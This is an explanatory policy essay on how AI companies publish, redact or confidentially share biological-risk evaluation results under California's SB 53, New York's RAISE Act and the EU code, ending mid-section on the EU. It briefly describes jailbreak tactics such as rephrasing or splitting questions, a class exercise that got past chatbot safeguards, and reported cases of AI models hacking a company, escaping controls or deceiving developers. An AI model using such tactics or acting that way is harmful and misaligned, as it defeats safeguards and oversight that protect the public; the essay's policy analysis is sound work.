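# Redacted public reports and confidential government disclosure of AI biological risk evaluations

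## Why biological test results are published only in part

AI companies test whether their most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon, but they publish only some of the results. To judge a company's claim that a model is safe to release, outsiders need to know what the testers asked, how well the model answered, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers out of it. An attacker could use some of the same information. For example, a list of the questions a model answers well would show an attacker which tasks it could help with.

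The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build AI models, describes the trade-off from the developers' side in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Fuller disclosure lets other researchers replicate and compare studies and gives the public more reason to trust the results. But it may also "increase the very risks" being studied by showing how someone could misuse AI.

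Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, while allowing them to redact passages to protect public safety or national security.

### Frameworks, model reports and thresholds

Developers publish two kinds of document that bear on biological risk. A frontier AI framework sets out a company's protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from all its most capable models, and it applies until the company revises it. A model report, also called a system card or model card, covers the safety testing of one model and usually appears on the day that model is released.

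The framework contains capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, and in the model report the company states whether it thinks its new model has reached one. In biology, a threshold usually describes what certain people could do with the model's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives an invented example of a danger a developer might consider: a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. No company can test that directly, so testers measure something related and use the results to argue whether the model has reached the threshold. Much of the dispute over model reports is about how good that argument is.

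### Three ways of testing

A ChemBio evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological evaluations distinguishes benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Testers can run it on every new model, usually with automatic grading, so it is cheap to run and its scores can be compared across models. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a harmless example that tests whether a model can troubleshoot ordinary laboratory protocols. OpenAI included ProtocolQA in the model report for o3, but replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but as McCaslin and colleagues point out, outsiders can follow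 such a change only if the company documents it, and scores on the altered version cannot be compared directly with published scores on the original.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and adapt as they go. Suppose a developer tells a model to refuse every question about growing baker's yeast, and a microbiologist then spends an afternoon trying to get the answers anyway by rephrasing questions, posing as a teacher, or splitting a suspicious question into several harmless-looking ones. The exercise tests both the safeguards and the knowledge behind them, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. It is harder to repeat than a benchmark because another microbiologist would try different approaches.

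Uplift studies test people rather than the model. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with a model or with existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define what these studies measure as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The task can be benign. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, are funding a large study in a physical laboratory to test whether AI helps non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks.

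Measuring how much a chatbot helps requires a comparison group. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to see whether an untrained person could get help towards a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had circumvented the safeguards and had four candidate pathogens, with guidance on further steps. The result is alarming and is evidence that the safeguards of the time were weak. It does not show how much the chatbots added, because no parallel group of students spent the hour with a search engine. For roughly this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues think safety research relies too heavily on benchmarks and red-teaming, and they want it to centre on studies of human users. Such studies are slow, though, and companies release models quickly.

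### What a score can show

A score means little without a standard for what counts as good or bad. In another of their invented examples, McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which a novice scores 60%. If a model scores below 60%, the developer takes that as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. If the model scores above 60%, the developer has only minor evidence that it has the skill and must test further. Easy tests therefore provide less evidence about strong models than about weak ones, so as models improve, developers' conclusions depend more on expensive studies and on judgement.

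Even a low score is ambiguous. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance through their choice of prompts, tools, extra training (fine-tuning), and number of attempts, a process called elicitation. A model that fails on one plain prompt may pass with a literature search tool and twenty tries. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers put too little effort into elicitation, or that safeguards were on and the model refused to answer. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers cannot always tell which from published reports.

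Elicitation is therefore one of the things an outside reviewer most needs to know about. But a description of the methods is also close to a set of instructions for drawing more capability out of the model. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their methods, but the Forum did not find enough consensus for that. It recommended sharing the details only within trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. It suggested that the public might get a rougher measure, such as the number of hours the testers spent.

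### How true information can do harm

The term for these worries, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The clearest example is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous if a competent person could work out the details alone.

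An attention hazard is subtler, and it explains more of what is left out of model reports. Someone who wants to do harm faces a very large number of possible routes, most of them poor. Pointing to the promising ones saves that person the search, even if every fact involved is already in the public literature. A developer may therefore have reason to withhold information that is already public. Well-made biological tests are especially prone to this hazard because their designers pick out the steps that experts consider both difficult and important. One project on the Frontier Model Forum's list of grants produced about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, and its makers held back the dataset, the tool for using it and the related research papers until a review of the information hazards was complete.

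Bostrom warns that concealment carries its own risk, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. He adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

The concept of an information hazard does not determine how much a developer should withhold. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can cause harm, but expressly declined to weigh those harms against the benefits of openness. A company that cites an information hazard has given a reason for withholding results, but the size of the hazard remains open to argument.

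How much to publish also depends on the test result. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum hold that a company should publish more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the detail to check the claim and it gives an attacker little to work with. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible, but the drawback is that the public gets less evidence as models become more dangerous.

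### Redaction and omission

A developer can leave something out of a published document by redacting it, which means removing it and marking or describing the removal, or by omitting it without any sign that it is missing.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate careful redaction with a made-up test question and answer. They black out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but a note in place of the steps gives their number and length, about 600 words. Another line places the question at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty. Readers can see how demanding the test is and how detailed an answer it requires without learning how to do the work.

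An unmarked omission is harder for readers to question than a redaction. When text is redacted, a reader can at least ask for the reason, or ask whether anybody independent has read the missing text. When a report gives a model's score on an internal test but does not mention that the safeguards were on throughout, nothing prompts the reader to ask about them. Safety teams write these reports to tight commercial schedules, and some omissions are surely oversights. But the reader cannot tell an oversight from a deliberate omission, and McCaslin and colleagues say that model reports frequently leave out basic details of method.

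Bostrom's warning that concealing information can draw attention to it complicates the preference for redaction. Anyone can see from a visible redaction that something was considered worth hiding, and where it was. A developer that sincerely fears drawing attention to a hazard may have an honest reason to leave a topic out altogether, or to describe a cut so vaguely that the description is of little use.

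### What a good arrangement would look like

In principle, a fairly simple arrangement can serve both the public and security. The developer publishes a report that marks where material has been left out, and gives a government body the fuller material in confidence. That material can be called a confidential annex, whether or not any law uses the term. Someone independent who has read the annex then makes a public statement about it, called an attestation, which gives readers a reason to trust the omissions. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent party, and print that party's statement in the report. Their candidates for this role include the government institutes that test frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards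 and Innovation (CAISI).

In practice, one of the pieces is often missing. A report may have unmarked gaps. The government may receive a document on a different subject from the public report, in which case officials cannot vouch for the public version. Officials may also see everything without reporting any of it to the public. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme sorts information into material for the public, material for trusted networks and material to keep private, but it has no step for members of the trusted network to tell the public what they saw.

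### From voluntary reports to a legal duty

Model reports began as a voluntary practice. The Frontier Model Forum lists eighteen public documents from 2023 and 2024 that deal with biological evaluations of AI, including OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, but cautions that some mention an evaluation without describing it in depth. Companies also signed voluntary pledges, first to the White House and then in the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By July 2025, every member of the Forum had outlined its measures against misuse, according to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

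California first tried to turn such promises into law with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits, given the state's Attorney General redacted copies of developers' safety records, and let the Attorney General request the unredacted ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it rested on too little evidence about what AI systems can do, and commissioned a group of academics and policy experts to reconsider the issue. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

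Wiener took up the motto and announced in July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was rebuilding a second bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations. Legislators then narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed assessments of models that companies use internally from the public reports. Summaries of those assessments would instead go confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

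The Legislature gave its reason for SB 53 in the act's opening findings, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law made the existing practice mandatory. A system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires when a new model is released, so today's system cards may look much like the earlier voluntary ones.

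SB 53 did not restore one part of SB 1047. Developers who redact a report must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the statute does not require them to send it to the state, and the confidential summaries that Cal OES receives concern internal use of models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while empowering government to verify it. For the redacted parts of a biological evaluation, the law relies much more on trust than on verification.

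*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed with their own transparency laws for frontier AI. More developers' reports will be published under a legal duty, with some of the biology removed. It is unclear how much of a safety claim outsiders can still check after these cuts, or whether developers remove the same things. If they don't, differences between two companies' reports may reflect what each company removed as much as the models themselves.

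## How California's redaction rule works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets out its rules on publication and redaction in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The section leaves most decisions about biological detail to the developer.

### Who must publish, and what

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish anything about risk.

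A smaller frontier developer must still publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but the report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer could comply without mentioning that the model had done alarmingly well on a biology test.

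Large developers must also write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, tests for them and uses third parties. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Its transparency reports must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

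These assessments concern "catastrophic risk". In biology, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon, and so contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Information that a model outputs does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form outside AI models.

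### What a developer may redact

Subdivision (f) lets developers redact the documents they publish under the section to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Biological details will mostly fall under public safety or national security, though a developer might call its elicitation methods a trade secret. The rule covers frameworks as well as transparency reports, so a developer could redact part of a biological threshold.

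A redaction must be "necessary" to serve one of these purposes, but the chapter does not define the word. On a strict reading, a developer may remove only what it cannot publish in a safer form. For example, it could remove a pathogen's name but would have to leave in the model's score. On a looser reading, it may make any cut that plausibly lowers the risk. Lawyers who advise companies lean towards the strict reading, though their advice does not bind courts. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes the permitted redactions as narrow and allowed "only as necessary", and another firm, ZwillGen, warns that excessive redaction may undercut a company's disclosures.

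SB 53's wording does not settle whether a developer may redact information that is already public. For example, a developer might black out a list of published papers that its model drew on, because the list would lead an attacker to the most promising route. A critic could argue that this redaction cannot be necessary, because SB 53 excludes publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk. The developer probably has the better argument, since that exclusion applies to what a model outputs, while the law allows redactions to protect public safety in general.

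The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The limit is sensible because a precise description can reveal what the redaction hides, but it also lets the developer decide how much to say about its own redactions. A developer that believed even admitting to a redaction would help an attacker could omit the description entirely, though it would struggle to explain what an attacker could learn from a line like "one passage removed for public safety".

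Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute does not specify when the five years begin, though it is presumably at publication. The duty covers only what the developer redacted from the document, so it does not clearly extend to the transcripts, raw scores and laboratory notes behind it.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer tested a model's biological abilities under such a contract, a confidentiality clause might override the duties to publish the results and to describe what is missing.

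### Who decides

The developer chooses what to remove, writes the description and publishes the report no later than the day it releases the model. No official reviews the redactions beforehand, and the chapter contains no procedure for challenging one.

No agency can write binding rules on redaction under the chapter either. Cal OES can issue regulations, but only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to California's. The Department of Technology will advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and companies. An earlier draft let the Attorney General issue regulations on which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power too, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices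 California still has to make in implementing the law. The state can offer guidance on such questions, but it would have to go to court to enforce its view.

Letting developers decide first what to redact has practical advantages. They know their own tests best, and they release models often. A state office that reviewed every redaction would need biosecurity specialists and would have to store a growing collection of hazardous text. The drawback is that the company an embarrassing result would hurt most also decides whether that result is too dangerous to publish.

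### Why "summaries" matters more than "redactions"

A large developer has to publish only summaries of its assessments and results. Subdivision (f) applies when a developer redacts the document it publishes, and the developer has no duty to publish its internal test report. If the internal report has a paragraph on elicitation and the developer leaves it out of the system card, that omission is not a redaction. The developer therefore doesn't need a legal ground for the omission, and it doesn't have to describe the missing paragraph or keep it for five years.

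SB 53 has no test for distinguishing editing from redaction. A company could draft a full system card, replace two pages of biology with two sentences before publication, and call the change editing.

The gap appeared as the bill changed. The July 2025 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month, required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and to publish the results of any risk assessment, including assessments by outside contractors. It also required them to disclose any limits they had placed on a third party's freedom to discuss its findings. The redaction rule was already in the bill, so a developer who wanted to withhold a result would normally have had to redact it. By September, legislators had simplified the disclosure requirements and replaced "results" with "summaries", but had left the redaction rule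 much the same. The gap may well have been unintended.

An Attorney General could argue for a stricter reading, in which a summary of results must contain some results and a bare assurance that a model is safe is not enough. In its September comments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still describes a report that must include "the results of any risk assessments", although its outline of the bill's provisions uses the word "summaries". SB 53 also provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and the Legislature called for objective reporting in its findings. The stricter reading seems right, but it would require only a score or a comparison. It would be hard to argue that it also requires developers to publish the prompts, the number of attempts or a breakdown of scores by topic.

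A client alert in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), describes the transparency report as "summarizing" a model's capabilities, limitations and assessment results. ZwillGen's warning about excessive redaction is sound, but it can apply only to detail that a company has put into the document.

Large developers can bind themselves to disclose more than SB 53 requires. The law prohibits them from violating their own frameworks, so if a developer promised in its framework to publish every biology score obtained with safeguards off, the Attorney General could enforce the promise. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework. Beyond that, the statute only encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice.

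### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose a company tests whether its model can troubleshoot yoghurt-making, which stands in here for a dangerous process. It could publish the result in full:

> We gave the model 80 questions about batches of yoghurt that had failed to set. With its safeguards off, and given a literature search tool and ten attempts at each question, it answered 52 correctly (65%). Five dairy technicians averaged 58%. The model did best on contaminated starter cultures. Because the test covers only one stage of production, we judge the model to be below our threshold.

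It could publish the same paragraph with two redactions and a note:

> We gave the model 80 questions about batches of yoghurt that had failed to set. With safeguards off, ██████ and ten attempts at each question, it answered 52 correctly (65%). Five dairy technicians averaged 58%. The model did best on ██████. Because the test covers only one stage of production, we judge that the model is below our threshold.
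>
> *Two redactions for public safety: a tool that improved the model's answers, and the type of fault it diagnosed best. Together they would show a malicious user how to get the most help.*

Or it could publish a bare summary:

> We tested the model's ability to troubleshoot yoghurt production and judge that it is below our threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Full paragraph | Redacted paragraph | Bare summary |
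|---|---|---|---|
| Have a permitted ground for each cut | Nothing cut | Yes | No |
| Describe and justify each cut | Nothing cut | Yes | No |
| Keep the missing text for five years | Nothing cut | Yes | No |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Readers of the redacted paragraph still learn its most important fact, that the model outscored the technicians. The bare summary omits that fact but comes with fewer duties, so SB 53 makes it more burdensome to redact material than to omit it from the start.

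The Attorney General might still object to the bare summary because it reports a conclusion but no result, and so may fall short of what subdivision (c) requires. Without the technicians' score, readers may also think the model did badly. The company would answer that its judgement was honest and that the test covered only one stage of production. It could avoid most of the dispute by adding that the model scored higher than the technicians, which would reveal neither the search tool nor the type of fault.

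### What the Attorney General can do afterwards

Under SB 53, only large developers can face penalties, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could count as large. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in September 2025.

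A company can be penalized for four kinds of failure: not publishing or transmitting a required document in compliant form, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, not reporting a safety incident, and breaking its own framework. Unjustified redaction is not named. The Attorney General would have to argue, plausibly, that a system card with unnecessary or undescribed redactions is not a compliant document. It would be harder to penalize a company that publishes a properly redacted report and then discards the original text, because keeping a text is not the same as publishing, transmitting or reporting it. The duty to keep the original, which preserves the evidence, may have no penalty of its own. It is also unclear whether ten bad redactions in one system card would count as one violation or ten.

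The ban on false statements is broader than the redaction rule. Subdivision (e) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, so it can cover a blog post or an interview. It probably also covers the note attached to a redaction. A company that cited public safety to hide a badly run test would arguably be misleading readers about how it manages risk.

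During the September narrowing, legislators added an exception to the ban for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and this turns out to be wrong. If the company tested the model carefully, the exception should protect it. If it sincerely believed the claim but had tried each question only once, with the safeguards on, the Attorney General could argue that the claim was unreasonable. To make that case, he would need to know how the company ran the test, the kind of detail that redactions and summaries tend to remove.

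For this reason, critics doubt that the law will catch many violations. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objects that there is no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, provided they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity specialist on staff could well qualify. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, so an outside specialist who ran the same tests would not be covered.

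### Whether the Attorney General can get the retained text

SB 53 does not expressly give the Attorney General a right to see redacted text. But under its closing provisions, the act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so he keeps any investigative powers he already had.

Attorney General Rob Bonta used those powers against OpenAI in September 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he was investigating cybersecurity incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement does not name the statute behind the subpoena. But SB 53 does not protect retained text from such an investigation, and the five-year rule makes the text more likely to still exist. The Attorney General could probably obtain it by subpoena, at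 least once he had grounds to investigate.

The Attorney General may have trouble getting the unredacted text. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), alleges that the company responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegation. If the allegation is accurate, an Attorney General who demands the text behind a redaction may receive another redacted copy and have to press for the rest. This dispute is about hacking, and a company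 asked for biological test material would have a stronger safety reason to insist on special handling.

Bonta did not need SB 53 to bring the case. Press accounts describe claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, but none under SB 53. That law may have offered him little here. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident.

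The older law may also matter for biological claims. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test its models safely. If that theory succeeds, the Attorney General could try it against a company that published a misleading summary of its biology tests. SB 53's good-faith exception would not directly help the company, because it applies only to SB 53's own ban. The remedies could also exceed $1 million, since Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct, as well as change its practices.

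### What SB 1047 would have changed

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols, the bill's term for companies' plans for testing their models and preventing harm. He could have routinely compared the public and private versions without a subpoena or any prior suspicion. A developer that knew this would have had more reason to make only redactions it could defend.

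Developers would also have had to keep the unredacted text longer, for as long as the model remained available plus five years. A company that offered a model for four years would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for nine. Under SB 53, it could discard the text one year after withdrawing the model, assuming the five years run from publication.

SB 1047 would not have solved the whole problem. In biology, the most important details are often in the test results rather than the protocol, which only sets out a plan. The bill would have required developers to retain their assessment results, and the Assembly committee describes the Attorney General's power to request unredacted copies as covering the records generated under the bill in general. But the Attorney General would still have needed biosecurity experts to judge whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the developer.

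In February 2026, Senator Wiener predicted that SB 1047's outside audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He added that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month.

As of mid-November 2026, there is no sign of an amendment to the redaction rule, official guidance on it or a lawsuit about it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of their 2026 session, including bills on children's online safety and AI auditing. In August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. It wanted closer monitoring of models during training and testing, and better cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to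 strengthen its AI safety laws*.

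## What governments receive in confidence

In California, the developer keeps the unredacted text of a public report unless the Attorney General demands it. Governments do receive other material about frontier models in confidence, some of it every quarter. In California, and soon in New York, this material does not fill the gaps in the public reports, because the law requires a document on a different subject. The European Union's arrangement comes closest to a confidential annex.

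A confidential document can serve as an annex to a public report only if it covers the same tests and includes what the developer redacted. The annex is more useful if the public report mentions it, because readers then know which officials have seen the redacted material.

### California: summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The act does not define internal use, but it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use presumably means the company's own use of a model. Engineers may work with a new model for months before any customer sees it. One danger the California Legislature had in mind was a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during that work.

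The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the change. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter may have nothing to send, though it would be breaking its own framework if it had promised quarterly assessments there.

The company in the earlier example tested its model on 80 questions about failed batches of yoghurt, then redacted the search tool that helped the model and the type of fault it diagnosed best. Its public report covers what a customer could do with the model, while its summary for Cal OES covers what could go wrong inside the company, such as an employee misusing the model or the model escaping its controls. The testers may have used the same 80 questions for both assessments, and the company is free to paste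 the unredacted paragraph into the summary. But it could write only that few employees can use the model with its safeguards off, that it logs their requests, and that it therefore considers the risk low. That could be a fair summary of an internal risk assessment, but Cal OES would learn nothing from it about the search tool.

The two assessments can honestly reach different conclusions about the same model. A company knows who its employees are and can watch what they do, but a released model may have millions of users. The company might therefore need much less biological testing to conclude that internal use is safe than to conclude that release is.

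The deadlines also differ, because a transparency report is due by the day a model is released, while the summaries are due on a calendar schedule. If a company starts using a model in January and releases it in late May, its first summary may describe an early version two months before the public report appears. SB 53 does not require the company to update that summary when it publishes the report, or to explain any difference between them.

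Developers have no express right to redact the summaries, since the redaction clause applies only to documents they publish. This makes little practical difference, because a developer can leave almost anything out of a summary. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements is not limited to public ones, so it should cover summaries sent to Cal OES. The maximum penalty for failing to send a compliant summary is the same as for failing to publish a compliant report.

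The transparency report need not mention the summaries. The public framework must describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, but readers cannot learn from either document what the company concluded or whether it sent a summary on time.

Within Cal OES, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the summaries, which are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason was that such assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety if made public. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and certain whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not cover the internal-use summaries. From 2027, Cal OES must also publish anonymized information about incidents each year, but the law does not require it to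 publish even aggregate information about the summaries.

Incident reports are the other confidential material that developers must send to Cal OES, normally within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An alarming score on a biology test does not qualify as an incident, even if the model outscores every expert on pathogen work. Most of the categories require actual harm, and the only exception covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception.

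### How internal-use assessments became confidential

Legislators moved these assessments from the public reports to the confidential channel to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amended bill is dated 5 September 2025, and the committee heard it six days later. The committee's analysts cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

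Under the earlier version, a developer could have redacted a dangerous passage, and the public would still have seen the rest of the assessment. Now the whole summary is confidential, including harmless facts such as how many models the company assessed and whether it found anything that needed fixing. A company may publish these facts voluntarily.

The change is easy to miss. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written by Gluck for the Future of Privacy Forum, correctly lists the duty to send the summaries to Cal OES, but the commentary beside it describes SB 53 as requiring companies to publish them. Someone relying on that commentary could search a company's website for a document the company has no duty to post.

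### The Cal OES portal

The confidential channel now exists as a secure portal, linked from Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. By August 2026 the page listed two kinds of submission: reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments. The list does not include unredacted frameworks or system cards. For the summaries, the page quotes the statute's wording on timing but gives no instructions on length, format or biological content.

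A company that has followed the default schedule since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 would have sent about three summaries by the end of September. Outsiders cannot check this, because neither the companies nor Cal OES has to publish a count. The summaries may well be detailed and useful, but the statute requires only that companies send them, and only when they have made an assessment.

### New York: similar summaries, with power to ask for more

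New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators replaced its text before that date, so descriptions written in 2025 can be misleading.

The original version would have given state officials much more. According to Gluck, it would have required developers to publish their safety protocols with appropriate redactions and send the redacted copies to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Developers would also have had to record the tests and results behind their assessments, and keep them where reasonably possible. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* adds that developers would have had to make unredacted protocols available to both offices. The test results would not automatically have gone to either office, because developers only had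 to keep them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53. The new article drops the duty to give officials the unredacted protocol and has the same redaction rule as California's law.

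Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to DIGIT, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. As in California, these summaries cover a different subject from the public report on a released model, and the public report need not mention them. A company that redacts a biology result from its system card does not have to send that result to DIGIT.

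New York gives its officials somewhat more control over the summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. DIGIT may pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. Its annual report, which starts in 2028, may include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, unless publication would compromise public safety, national security, trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. DIGIT could therefore publish a general account of what it learned from the summaries. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to do so.

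The larger difference is DIGIT's power to make rules. It may consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and the act's examples include sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. If DIGIT required unredacted frameworks, it would see any capability thresholds that a company had withheld from the public. The list of examples is open-ended, so the office could arguably require unredacted transparency reports too. The legislators who removed the old duty also gave the office this power, which suggests that they left open whether a rule could restore it, though developers might object that a rule cannot restore what legislators deliberately removed.

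Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its reporting portal on 10 November 2026 and expects large developers to register before the RAISE Act takes effect. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department's guidance requires internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the first period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries will be due by 30 April.

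The act also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" that gives their business names and addresses, principal owners and contact people. It contains nothing about model safety. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed one.

Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae. Unless DIGIT uses its rulemaking power or a company volunteers more, the reviewers will see only the redacted versions available to the public.

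Lawmakers have already proposed a successor, the RAISE Act 2.0. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would require quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, a senior officer's certification of filings, and outside audits. The quarterly reports would give the state more information, but on yet another subject.

### The EU: a full report for the regulator

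Under the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a developer first writes a full, confidential report for the regulator and then prepares a summary for the public.

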